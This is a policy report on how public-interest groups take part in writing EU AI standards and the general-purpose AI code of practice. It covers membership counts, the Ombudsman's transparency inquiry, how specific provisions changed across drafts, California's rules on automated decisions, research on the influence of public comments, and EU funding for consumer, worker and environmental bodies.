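How many public-interest participants have managed to get in? Two counts from early 2025 seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| When | January 2025 | from March 2025 |
| Method | Campaigners sorted members by affiliation | Experts answered a questionnaire |
| Counted | 143 members of JTC 21 | Experts in JTC 21's working groups |
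| Result | 55% companies or consultancies, 16% academics, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics or "independents" |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that business dominated the committee. The Commission cited the questionnaire in its reply to the Ombudsman but said it had no official statistics of its own.

Most of the gap could come from how consultants are classified. The campaigners' 55% is about 79 of the committee's 143 members, which leaves 64 who work for neither companies nor consultancies. If eight of the 79 were freelance consultants who ticked "independent" in the questionnaire, the non-business count would rise to 72, a majority. Either label can be reasonable. A consultant who advises AI companies on compliance may belong to no company and still have a commercial interest in the outcome, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants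 to disclose their clients.

The result could also depend on who answered the questionnaire. If 60% of the 64 non-business members replied, but only 45% of the 79 business members did, there would be 38 replies from the first group and 36 from the second, again a majority for non-business members. People who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to fill in a form about it. The Commission's reply did not give the response rate, and the full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders cannot check them.

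The two counts also covered slightly different groups at different times. People join and leave, and an expert can follow a working group without attending the plenary committee.

The campaigners' count is more useful for judging who has influence because it separates companies and consultancies from everyone else. The questionnaire's "more than half" combines ministry officials, professors and trade unionists, who may want very different things, and it does not show how many members represent civil society. Neither count shows how many hours people worked, who wrote the first draft of a clause, or whether the people on the list in 2025 were there in 2022. On the campaigners' figures, business members outnumber civil society members by about six to one. If each business member worked 200 hours a year and each civil society member 100, the ratio in working time would be twelve to one.

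### Opening the process and speeding it up

The task group behind the questionnaire began in January 2023, when ETUC and SBS jointly proposed it. ETUC has led it from the start, and ANEC's Cezara Popovici joined as co-chair in 2025. Some civil society groups, a few companies and the Commission take part in its monthly meetings. The task group moved from Working Group 2 to Working Group 1, which advises on strategy, because inclusiveness concerned all of JTC 21's work.

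Its best-known product is the newsletter, which explains in plain terms what JTC 21 and its ISO counterpart are doing. ETUC published the twelfth edition in December 2025. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and anyone can read it online. For an organisation deciding whether to get involved, it is probably the cheapest way to learn which draft is open and when. It does not replace a seat, since its writers cannot share confidential drafts.

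The task group also used the questionnaire results to propose ways to make the work more inclusive, but it posted the proposals on the same internal platform. JTC 21 published two documents on good practice in March 2025, one for its working groups.

While this group tried to bring people in, missed deadlines led CEN and CENELEC to narrow participation. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments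 in the next version of the standard.

The package gives more influence to people who were already involved. An expert who joined in November 2025 could not help write the six drafts, and a working-group member who had argued over a clause for two years might now get only one chance to comment on the result. CEN-CENELEC said that it had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. Both points matter, and a small group has some reason to welcome fewer meetings.

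Skipping the formal vote also changes groups' tactics. Suppose a consumer group finds that the risk management draft lets companies ignore complaints from users. Under the usual procedure, the group can raise this in the enquiry, and the drafters can fix the text before the formal vote. Under the new procedure, if the national bodies approve the draft, the flaw stays in the published standard, and companies can rely on it once the Commission cites the standard. The group then has to wait for the next version to get the flaw fixed, which could mean years more work for the person who made the comment. Its best chance is to persuade national bodies to vote no at the enquiry, since ANEC and ETUC have no vote.

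It is unclear whether EN 18286 took this shortcut. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the finished standard, records a "Closure of Vote" on 11 June 2026, which could refer to a separate formal vote or to approval based on the enquiry. The standard was published by the end of July, about six months before the date in the earlier catalogue entry.

The other drafts have moved more slowly. While the EN 18286 enquiry was open, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the risk management standard should follow soon. The boards had wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but by early December EN 18286 was still the only one. The package has narrowed participation in the six drafts but has not yet delivered them on time.

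### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The secrecy around these drafts led Corporate Europe Observatory to complain to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. While preparing a report on AI standards, the group had sent the Commission questions in December 2024. The Commission answered that it was not responsible for the content that the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it", and two of the group's campaigners met officials a week later. In May 2025 the group sent a legal paper it had commissioned and asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2 and the affiliations of JTC 21's experts.

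In their complaint, the campaigners asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. They modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover membership, conflicts of interest and transparency.

In August the Commission turned down the request for documents. It said that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held nothing that showed affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office had logins to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its files. The answer about affiliations was accurate, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. On minutes, the Commission seems to have distinguished between holding a document and being able to open it on somebody else's website.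 The campaigners could have asked the Commission to reconsider but did not.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a request for internal papers, including a list of members with their affiliations. She thought the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them.

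The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and pointed to its observers and its review of the drafts. But it still refused to release drafts, minutes or agendas. It argued that a standard has legal effect only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not extend to these documents, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

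On that reading, the public can see the draft at the enquiry and the final text after citation, but nobody has to disclose who argued for which clause. This is a defensible reading of the 2024 ruling, which concerned finished standards. It does not address the complaint's main point, that interested parties make the important choices before the text becomes law.

The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules, because a ban on conflicts of interest would shut out the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it does not apply to the other requests. Publishing a list of experts and their employers, for example, would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that it would have to assess how releasing the membership or documents would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which depends on selling standards. A list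 of names and employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales much.

Anjinho took up the remaining question on 30 April 2026 in a second letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. But the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards organisations more open.

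The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which mentions the request but not the finding.

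The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The inquiry produced a far more detailed account of the process than the Commission had given before, including the only published summary of the questionnaire, but the suggestions do not bind the Commission or CEN-CENELEC. Reaching this outcome took 23 months from the group's first questions, and the group still had no right to the minutes or the list of affiliations.

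## Has taking part changed the text of the rules?

Taking part has changed the text in places, but public-interest groups can seldom prove they caused a change. In the EU's code for general-purpose AI, they probably helped to keep outside testing of the most capable models and to strengthen the reporting of serious incidents. They also lost a requirement that companies treat large-scale discrimination as a risk of their models, and won back only part of it.

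A group's participation can be called "effective" if the group is present during drafting, stays until drafting ends, changes the text, or changes what companies do through the new text. Headcounts of meetings and committees measure only presence. ANEC, which worked on the quality management standard from the beginning, also stayed. We can't tell from a group's presence or persistence whether any clause changed as a result, and a change to a voluntary code may have no effect on a company that refuses to sign it.

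### Why credit is hard to assign

The code is the best place to look for influence on the text, because the chairs published three drafts and explained their changes in notes attached to the second and third. But the chairs mostly attribute requests to "stakeholders", a term that includes companies such as Google as well as children's charities.

The drafters also changed the text for their own reasons. The second draft attached performance indicators to many commitments, such as the number of days a company had to publish a report. The chairs dropped them all from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), partly because they thought companies could game the numbers. A company that wanted less paperwork and a safety researcher who thought the indicators were poor could both see this as a success.

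Companies rarely ask for more work, so when a draft becomes stricter, the idea probably came from someone else or from the chairs. The change alone is not enough to identify a particular group.

This table follows three provisions through the drafts.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory risk | Compulsory risk, more narrowly defined | For "potential consideration" | Not among the four named risks, but fundamental rights are a type of risk to consider |
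| Outside testing before release | Required | Required in two situations | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions |
| Publishing safety reports | Required, with redactions | Required, but a summary will do | Only where necessary | Only where necessary, in summary |

### Discrimination and child-abuse material

The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. It listed six systemic risks that companies had to assess: large-scale illegal discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and manipulation. The chairs had not decided how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so they asked participants.

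The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on the compulsory list of risks, though the chairs excluded deliberate misuse of a model. It also required companies to consider child-abuse material and intimate images when they looked for additional risks.

The third draft cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination, child-abuse material and intimate images were listed in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". A company had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The chairs said some of the risks they had left out were serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, and the laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

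Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built on a large language model, and the model marks down CVs that mention a women's football team. The second draft required the model's developer to look for large-scale discrimination of this kind. Under the third draft, the developer could argue that the problem does not come from advanced capabilities, because older and weaker models make the same mistake, and leave it to the firm that sells the hiring tool.

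Public-interest groups objected quickly. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had joined three of the four working groups, called the change "unacceptable" in its comments on the draft. In April 2025, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking her to put the missing risks on the main list. The 5Rights Foundation published their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain, and academics in Eindhoven, Lyon and Berkeley.

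The signatories answered three arguments for the shorter list. One was that the code should build on safety frameworks companies already used. They replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs had cited contained no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child-abuse material.

Another argument was that these risks arise more in finished products than in the underlying models. The signatories pointed out that the Act gives model providers their own duties, regardless of what other firms must do, and that how a company trains and tunes a model affects the risk.

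This reply has become stronger since it was made. The chairs were relying on the Act's high-risk rules for hiring tools to make a compulsory check on models unnecessary, but the Omnibus later delayed those rules by 16 months. The chairs could not have known this in March 2025.

The last argument was that a systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities. The signatories had a weaker case here, because the Act's definition begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. They argued that a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights should also count, and cited legislators who had negotiated the Act and complained about the draft in their own letter in late March.

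The final code gave them part of what they had asked for. It names fundamental rights among the types of risk that companies should consider, but it singles out the same four risks as the third draft for particular attention, according to ALLAI. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, had asked in March for a broader approach to systemic risk and welcomed it in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). EPD was glad to see democratic processes mentioned but found the wording too vague to protect elections.

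Companies are unlikely to have asked for the broader wording, since it gives them more to consider. But the legislators made the same complaint as the civil society groups, and the legislators' letter probably carried more weight because the Commission has to work with Parliament. The campaigners may have helped by keeping attention on the issue, but that is a smaller claim than saying they changed the text.

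### Outside testing

Groups that wanted outside testing partly succeeded. The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or another qualified evaluator. Some participants wanted stricter rules, while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. The chairs reported that providers in particular thought the field of evaluators was too young, found the testing burdensome, and feared that it would become a system of official approval before release.

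The second draft made concessions to the providers. A company did not need outside assessors if it could show that its model added no risks beyond those of models already on the EU market and it had the expertise to assess the risks itself. A company that did use assessors could disagree with their conclusions as long as it explained why.

The third draft only partly supports WITNESS's accusation that the chairs had retreated from outside evaluation as the default. Compared with the second draft, it made outside assessment the normal rule for every risk a company had identified, and set stricter conditions for an exemption. To count as "similarly safe", a new model had to score no higher than an existing one on the relevant tests and have no additional capabilities. So if a company's previous model solved 60% of the problems in a hacking test and its new one solved 65%, the company could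 not claim the exemption by comparing the two.

The third draft was weaker in other ways. It did not require outside assessment until 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's rules for these models took effect. A company that searched for a qualified assessor but found none could go ahead without one, though it had to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The company could also turn away any assessor who refused to protect its trade secrets, even if that left it without an assessor.

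The signatories of the April letter noticed that the shorter list of compulsory risks also weakened this commitment. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company itself had identified. If the company in the hiring example did not select discrimination, no outside assessor had to look for it.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the final code kept the third-party evaluation requirement and its two main exemptions, for similarly safe models and for companies that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. WITNESS regretted the lack of a "more robust third-party evaluation requirement" but praised the code for requiring independent testing and audits of high-capability models.

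Providers had pushed for a voluntary commitment and did not get one, so public-interest groups clearly gained something. But the chairs had already put outside testing in the first draft, before anyone could comment on it. Public-interest comments probably helped the chairs hold their position rather than giving them the idea.

### Publishing safety reports

The loss on public transparency is easier to explain because the chairs said who had asked for the change. The first draft committed companies to publishing their safety frameworks and the reports on individual models, with redactions for security and commercial secrets. Providers objected that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs eased the redaction rules and let companies publish a summary, such as the "model card" that many already release with a new model.

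The third draft went further, requiring companies to publish only where this was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. One of the providers' objections had been that the earlier text departed from the Act, and the chairs explained that the new wording followed it more closely. The final code keeps the condition on publishing and calls only for summaries.

The chairs noted that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry. The looser wording may therefore change little while companies choose to publish, but it gives outsiders much weaker grounds to object if one stops.

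CAIDP also objected that the third draft obliged providers to publish only their contact details and left it to them whether to publish information about data and models. That was accurate, but the first draft, too, had only encouraged companies to consider publishing this documentation, so this was hardly a new concession to industry. CAIDP wanted the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout the code. Here the groups failed to win a new commitment, rather than losing one that the drafters had already written.

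WITNESS, by contrast, credited the final code with requiring "detailed, publicly accessible documentation" of models. But the documentation goes to the AI Office on request and to firms that build on the model. A group's account of what it achieved therefore needs checking against the text, even when the group has no reason to exaggerate.

### Smaller gains and a contested one

Some of the clearest improvements came in the rules on serious incidents, which attracted much less attention. Under the second draft, companies were to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and disruption to power supplies. The list left out breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which the Act also counts as serious incidents. After several participants objected, the chairs replaced the passage with rules adapted from the Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Under the third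 draft, a company had to report a breach of fundamental-rights law within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

Participants also told the chairs that 12 months was too short a time to keep incident records, and the third draft raised the period to 36 months. The chairs did not say who had asked for the change. Companies had no obvious reason to want to keep records three times as long, so the request probably came from civil society, academics or public authorities.

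The chairs were more specific about whistleblowers. Small companies and civil society organisations had supported a reference to the EU's whistleblowing directive, while others worried that paraphrasing the directive would create legal confusion. The chairs moved the reference into the explanatory material and replaced it with a short promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The promise also covered firms with fewer than 50 employees that the directive does not reach. A campaigner could fairly describe the result as either a gain or a loss.

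On copyright, CAIDP complained that the third draft weakened protection for creators. According to *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the final chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with firmer commitments. Writers, publishers and picture agencies, some with a large commercial stake, had also lobbied hard on this point, so a public-interest group cannot claim much of the credit.

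Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, another law firm's summary, notes that the final code gives less detail than earlier drafts on what companies should put in their risk frameworks and relies more on general principles. This gives companies that sign more room to decide what the principles require. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, which leaves them subject to the Act's duties but not to the wording that participants argued over.

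### Changes to AI standards

Nobody outside the committee can trace an AI standard in this way because the working drafts are confidential. A group that won a better clause would struggle to show its earlier wording. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC and ETUC with contributing to the quality management standard, but they could have contributed without changing the text.

The best-documented choice in that standard, treating risk as harm rather than as a threat to the company's own objectives, suits consumer and rights groups. But it was the Commission that had judged the international definition unsuitable. ANEC and ETUC may have argued for the same result inside the committee, but they cannot prove it from the public record.

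Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft with the finished standard, so a group could publish its enquiry comments and mark which ones the committee accepted. This would not cover the years of drafting before the enquiry, but it would give funders better evidence of the group's influence than a list of meetings attended.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rulemaking took longer, and the text changed in a clearer direction. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, first asked for views on automated decision-making in September 2021. It opened the formal rulemaking in November 2024, received hundreds of written comments, and published a narrower text in May 2025. Its board adopted the rules in July, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply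 with the part on automated decisions.

The most important change was to the definition. The 2024 proposal covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

A manager might use software to rank 200 job applicants and then interview the top ten. The proposal would have covered the software if its ranking was a key factor in the manager's decision. The final rules exclude it if the manager understands the ranking, weighs it against other relevant information, and has the authority to depart from it. An employer that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to keep a person in the process. This may help applicants if that person actually reviews the ranking, but applicants would have difficulty finding out whether that happened.

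The agency also dropped duties relating to behavioural advertising and to the training of automated systems. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had asked for narrower rules, as had Governor Gavin Newsom and some state legislators, who worried about cost and about the agency exceeding its powers. Unions and privacy groups had urged the agency to keep the broader version. The agency kept rules on significant decisions, including decisions about jobs, with rights to notice and, subject to exceptions, to opt out.

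The business side got most of what it wanted, but comments alone may not explain this. An agency criticized by the governor and the legislature has other reasons to retreat. A union or privacy group had to follow the subject for four years and still needed political allies at the end.

### What research on comments has found

Individual cases may be unusual, so studies that compare many rules are useful. Most of these studies concern US federal agencies, which must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This leaves a written record of each stage.

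In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and compared this with the change between the proposed and final rules. They found that agencies tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted, but found no such pattern for other commenters.

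This is evidence of a link, and it fits what happened in California, but it does not prove that the comments caused the changes. Businesses may have sent more useful information about costs and technical problems, which an agency would be right to consider. The method also measures the overall direction of a rule, so it could miss a consumer group that won one important definition in a rule that otherwise became looser.

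In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution, including the agency's records of contacts before it published each proposal. Industry had on average about 170 times as many of these early contacts as public-interest groups. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the comments after publication, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The agency's later changes weakened the rules far more often than they strengthened them.

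The early contacts matter because a study that starts with the published proposal misses any influence that came before it. If a company persuades an agency to leave a requirement out of the proposal, a researcher has no change to count. The comparison of the code's drafts has the same problem, since the chairs met model providers before the first draft came out. The air-toxics study also has limits. Air-toxics rules are highly technical and impose large costs on identifiable factories, so they may attract an unusually one-sided set of participants. Counting contacts also treats a short phone call and a long meeting alike.

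More recent work has used software to compare many more texts. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, examined comments on the rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. It linked organisations that commented to data on their wealth, and searched the final rules for language from the comments. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more likely to see the rules shift towards their comments. Matching words can mislead, because an agency may adopt an idea without borrowing the phrase, or use a common legal phrase that it would have chosen anyway.

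None of these studies randomly assigned experts to some groups and not others, so they cannot show how much a grant or a salary would have changed the rules. They do suggest that the money would be most useful before the official comment period. A group that can pay for help only during that period arrives after its opponents have been talking to the drafters for months, and has to persuade the drafters to undo choices they have already made.

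## How does the EU pay public-interest bodies to follow technical rules?

The EU pays four European organisations, one each for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms, to take part in writing technical standards. The first three are public-interest groups and together receive about €2.6 million a year for all sectors, from toys to AI. This money has helped keep them in the AI committee for years, but it probably pays for little more than one full-time AI expert among the three.

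### Who qualifies

The legal basis for the grants is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the general law on European standardisation. Annex III sets the eligibility criteria. An organisation must be non-governmental and non-profit, and its statutes must list representing its group's interests in European standardisation as a purpose. It also needs a mandate to do this from national non-profit organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. Consumer, environmental and social bodies must also be independent of industry.

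The mandate requirement stops a small Brussels office from claiming to speak for Europe's consumers without being asked. It also excludes most of the groups that know about AI and fundamental rights. Algorithm Audit, which is active in JTC 21, is a Dutch organisation and could not easily collect mandates from 17 other countries. Equinet has members across Europe, but they are national equality bodies that governments set up by law, not non-profit associations. European Digital Rights, a network of several dozen campaign groups, comes closer to meeting the geographic requirement. But it exists to defend rights online, so it would have to adopt standardisation as a formal purpose and fit under one of the four headings.

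The headings are the bigger obstacle. The regulation dates from 2012, when harmonised standards mostly concerned product safety, and its headings cover the people whom an unsafe machine or a polluting boiler would harm. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use in migration, such as those that help assess asylum applications. An asylum seeker is not a consumer of such a system and usually has no union. The nearest heading is "social interests", and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) holds that place. It could represent asylum seekers, but its members pay it to represent workers.

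Disability organisations have a similar problem. At a hearing on 3 March 2026, the European Disability Forum described financial barriers for civil society and unequal access, particularly at national level. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, recorded the hearing in *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

### What the status brings

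Article 5 of the regulation obliges CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart ETSI to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of the funded organisations. The duty covers choosing new projects, discussing technical content, commenting on drafts and revising existing standards. It does not give the organisations a vote or guarantee them a result.

The standards organisations must report to the Commission every year on how they have met this duty. For AI, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that its request for standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and "societal stakeholders" to take part. These reports give officials a regular chance to ask difficult questions, although the standards organisations are reporting on their own work.

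### How the grants work

The EU funds these bodies through operating grants and action grants. An operating grant covers an organisation's general running costs, such as salaries, rent and the work of coordinating members. An action grant covers one project with agreed tasks and an end date. ANEC, ETUC and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) receive operating grants, while Small Business Standards (SBS) receives action grants.

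Operating grants usually suit long rulemaking better than action grants. Suppose ANEC planned to spend the spring on toy safety, and JTC 21 then circulated a new draft on bias. With an operating grant, ANEC could move someone to that draft for a month. With an action grant for toy safety, it would probably have to request a change to the agreement first, and the comment period might end before it got an answer.

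Both forms of funding come under framework partnership agreements, which set goals for several years, while separate agreements release the money. EISMEA, the EU agency that runs the scheme, invited applications for new partnerships in early 2025. Applying takes work, even for established bodies. The first question in EISMEA's *Representation of SMEs, consumers, environmental interests and social interests in European standardisation* (2025), a list of questions and answers about the call, was whether applicants could have 50 pages for the application form.

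Under Article 17 of the regulation, the Commission may not automatically cut an operating grant when renewing it, which helps keep the income steady. EU rules once required such cuts for other organisations. But the EU's general budget rules allow an organisation only one operating grant a year, so ECOS, for example, could not add a second from the EU's environmental programme.

Groups outside the four categories can still receive action grants. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had used these to help civil society and small firms take part in AI standards work, and gave a link to one project under the Single Market Programme, the EU fund that also pays for the Annex III grants. It did not give the amount. A project like this could include a group such as Algorithm Audit, but only until the project ends.

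### How many experts the money buys

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman figures for the average yearly grant to each organisation, covering all its standards work. The table converts these grants into full-time posts. It assumes that an expert costs €100,000 a year, as in the earlier estimates, plus 25% for offices, administration and travel. It also assumes that 60% of the money goes to technical work and the rest to policy work, members and publicity, and that a tenth of the technical work is on AI.

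| Organisation | Average grant a year | Posts if all the money paid for experts | Posts on technical work | Posts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 11.0 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| **Three public-interest bodies** | **€2.57 million** | **20.6** | **12.3** | **1.2** |
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | 13.2 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

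The one-tenth share for AI is a guess, and probably a high one for organisations that also have to follow household appliances, medical devices, machinery and construction products. Doubling it would give the three public-interest bodies about two and a half AI experts, but they would have to take the extra post from their other work.

Annex III organisations can skip the national committee. Without it, the earlier estimate for standards work is 180 hours a year for each standard, plus 80 hours for the two plenary meetings. At that rate, ANEC's share would cover about six AI standards, ECOS's three and ETUC's one. ETUC would then have about 50 hours left for the year. It also leads JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, whose monthly meetings would take 36 of those hours at three hours each, including preparation, leaving about 14 for the newsletter.

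ETUC takes part in several working groups, so it must be giving AI more than a tenth of its effort or finding people and money elsewhere. Unions and consumer organisations can lend experts whose salaries do not appear in the grant, and foundations pay for some work. The averages may also be out of date, since the grants grew between 2015 and 2023. Even so, a body that depended on its grant alone could do only limited work on AI, and one resignation could leave it with nobody who knew the drafts.

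### What the 2025 evaluation found

The Commission evaluated the regulation in mid-2025 and was mostly favourable about the grants. It found that EU money offset most of the Annex III organisations' costs. The organisations did more technical, policy and publicity work than before, and took a larger part in technical committees and working groups. The Commission linked the growth in funding to the growing number of EU laws that rely on standards.

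These findings cover activity. A rise in the number of meetings ANEC attends does not show whether products became safer or a clause became stricter. The Commission was also evaluating a law it had proposed and a scheme it runs, though its conclusions were not all favourable. In December 2025 ECOS replied to the consultation on revising the law, and its summary of the evaluation lists balanced participation, speed and access to standards among the "major challenges" that remained (ECOS, 2025).

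Annex III organisations reported long processes, high costs and a shortage of skills, and said that fragmented participation at national level weakened their influence in Europe. For example, ANEC can win the argument for a clause in the working group, but if no consumer group sits on the national committees in Germany, France and Italy, those committees may vote without hearing why the clause matters.

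EU grants pay mainly for the European organisations and leave others to fund this national layer. Paying one person in each of the 27 member states to spend a tenth of their time on AI standards would cost about €340,000 a year at the rates in the table, nearly as much as ETUC's whole grant. In its list of demands for the new law, ANEC asks member states to set up frameworks to support participation.

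### A separate fund for finance

After the 2008 crisis, the EU had the same problem with financial rules but solved it differently. In 2010, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament published an appeal for a counterweight to the banking lobby. The appeal led to Finance Watch, which started work in 2011. From the end of that year, the Commission gave pilot grants to Finance Watch and to Better Finance, an existing federation of associations for investors and savers.

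Regulation (EU) 2017/826 then set aside up to €6 million for 2017 to 2020, roughly €1.5 million a year, for the two organisations it named as beneficiaries. They did not have to compete for the money, but they had to submit proposals every year for action grants, which covered at most 60% of eligible costs. The Single Market Programme took over the funding for 2021 to 2027.

According to the preamble to the 2017 regulation, a 2015 evaluation of the pilot phase concluded that the grants had generally achieved their objectives, but neither organisation had attracted stable and significant funding from donors independent of the financial industry. Both still needed EU support after several years of receiving it.

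Because of the 60% limit, the two groups had to raise another €1 million from other sources to use the full €1.5 million. The limit is meant to keep an organisation from depending entirely on the Commission. But the donors with the most money and the strongest interest in financial rules are banks and insurers, and a users' organisation cannot take their money without losing its purpose. AI groups would face the same difficulty with technology companies.

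The finance model concentrates money on one sector. At €125,000 a post, €1.5 million pays for 12 people, compared with about one on AI in the table. This comparison slightly overstates the finance groups' capacity to follow detailed rules, since they also follow legislation, supervision and consumer complaints. Still, the EU has been willing to pay for specialists in one field when Parliament saw a gap. But because the law names the beneficiaries, a better group that emerges later can't be funded this way until the law changes.

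### Paying your critics

An Annex III organisation that criticises the Commission's handling of standards is criticising a major funder.

There is little sign that EU funding has silenced ANEC, which names the EU and the European Free Trade Association as its financial supporters. ANEC wants a permanent team of officials and experts to replace the consultants who assess most standards for the Commission. It also warns that fast-tracking can weaken participation, while the Commission is pressing for speed. It would be harder to detect whether funded bodies withheld criticism. The complaint to the Ombudsman about AI standards came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which is outside the Annex III scheme, but one case is not enough to show that the funded bodies hold back.

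A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly the politics of such grants can change. The EU's environmental programme, LIFE, gives about €15 million a year in operating grants to some 30 environmental organisations. In January 2025 the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the Commission had paid groups to lobby for its own green policies. Piotr Serafin, the budget commissioner, told Parliament that it had been inappropriate for some departments to sign agreements that obliged organisations to lobby its members. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, led the criticism. An attempt in committee to block the programme's spending plan narrowly failed at the end of March.

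The critics made a serious argument that if officials pay a group to campaign for a proposal, Parliament may mistake the campaign for independent public support, and taxpayers who oppose the proposal will have helped pay for the campaign. On 1 April the Commission acknowledged that some work programmes attached to the grants contained "undue lobbying activities". A week later the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU had no reliable overview of its payments to non-governmental organisations.

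The groups' defenders pointed out that the organisations had written these work programmes themselves, so the documents did not prove that officials had ordered the lobbying. They also argued that environmental groups have far less money than the companies they oppose, and that public funding lets legislators hear from both. The two sides disagree about whether a grant pays for a group's general operation or for a particular message. The Commission kept the grants but took lobbying of specific institutions out of the work programmes.

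Public-interest standards bodies have an easier case to make than environmental campaigners, because most of their work is technical comment in committees that the law requires to include them. The EU also funds CEN and CENELEC themselves, and small firms receive more than any of the public-interest bodies, so the scheme does not favour one political side. But the change affects what a consumer group can do when it finds a serious flaw in a cited standard. Its last resort is to persuade a national government or the European Parliament to object, and if its EU grant cannot pay for approaching members of Parliament, it needs other money to do that.

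Yearly funding adds the more ordinary risk that it will not be renewed. An organisation's work on AI spanned six budget years from JTC 21's first day to the first finished standard. The Single Market Programme ends in December 2027, the month the rules for hiring tools start and eight months before the last high-risk rules do. Funding after that depends on the EU's next seven-year budget. A manager who gives an AI specialist a permanent contract takes on some of that risk for the organisation.

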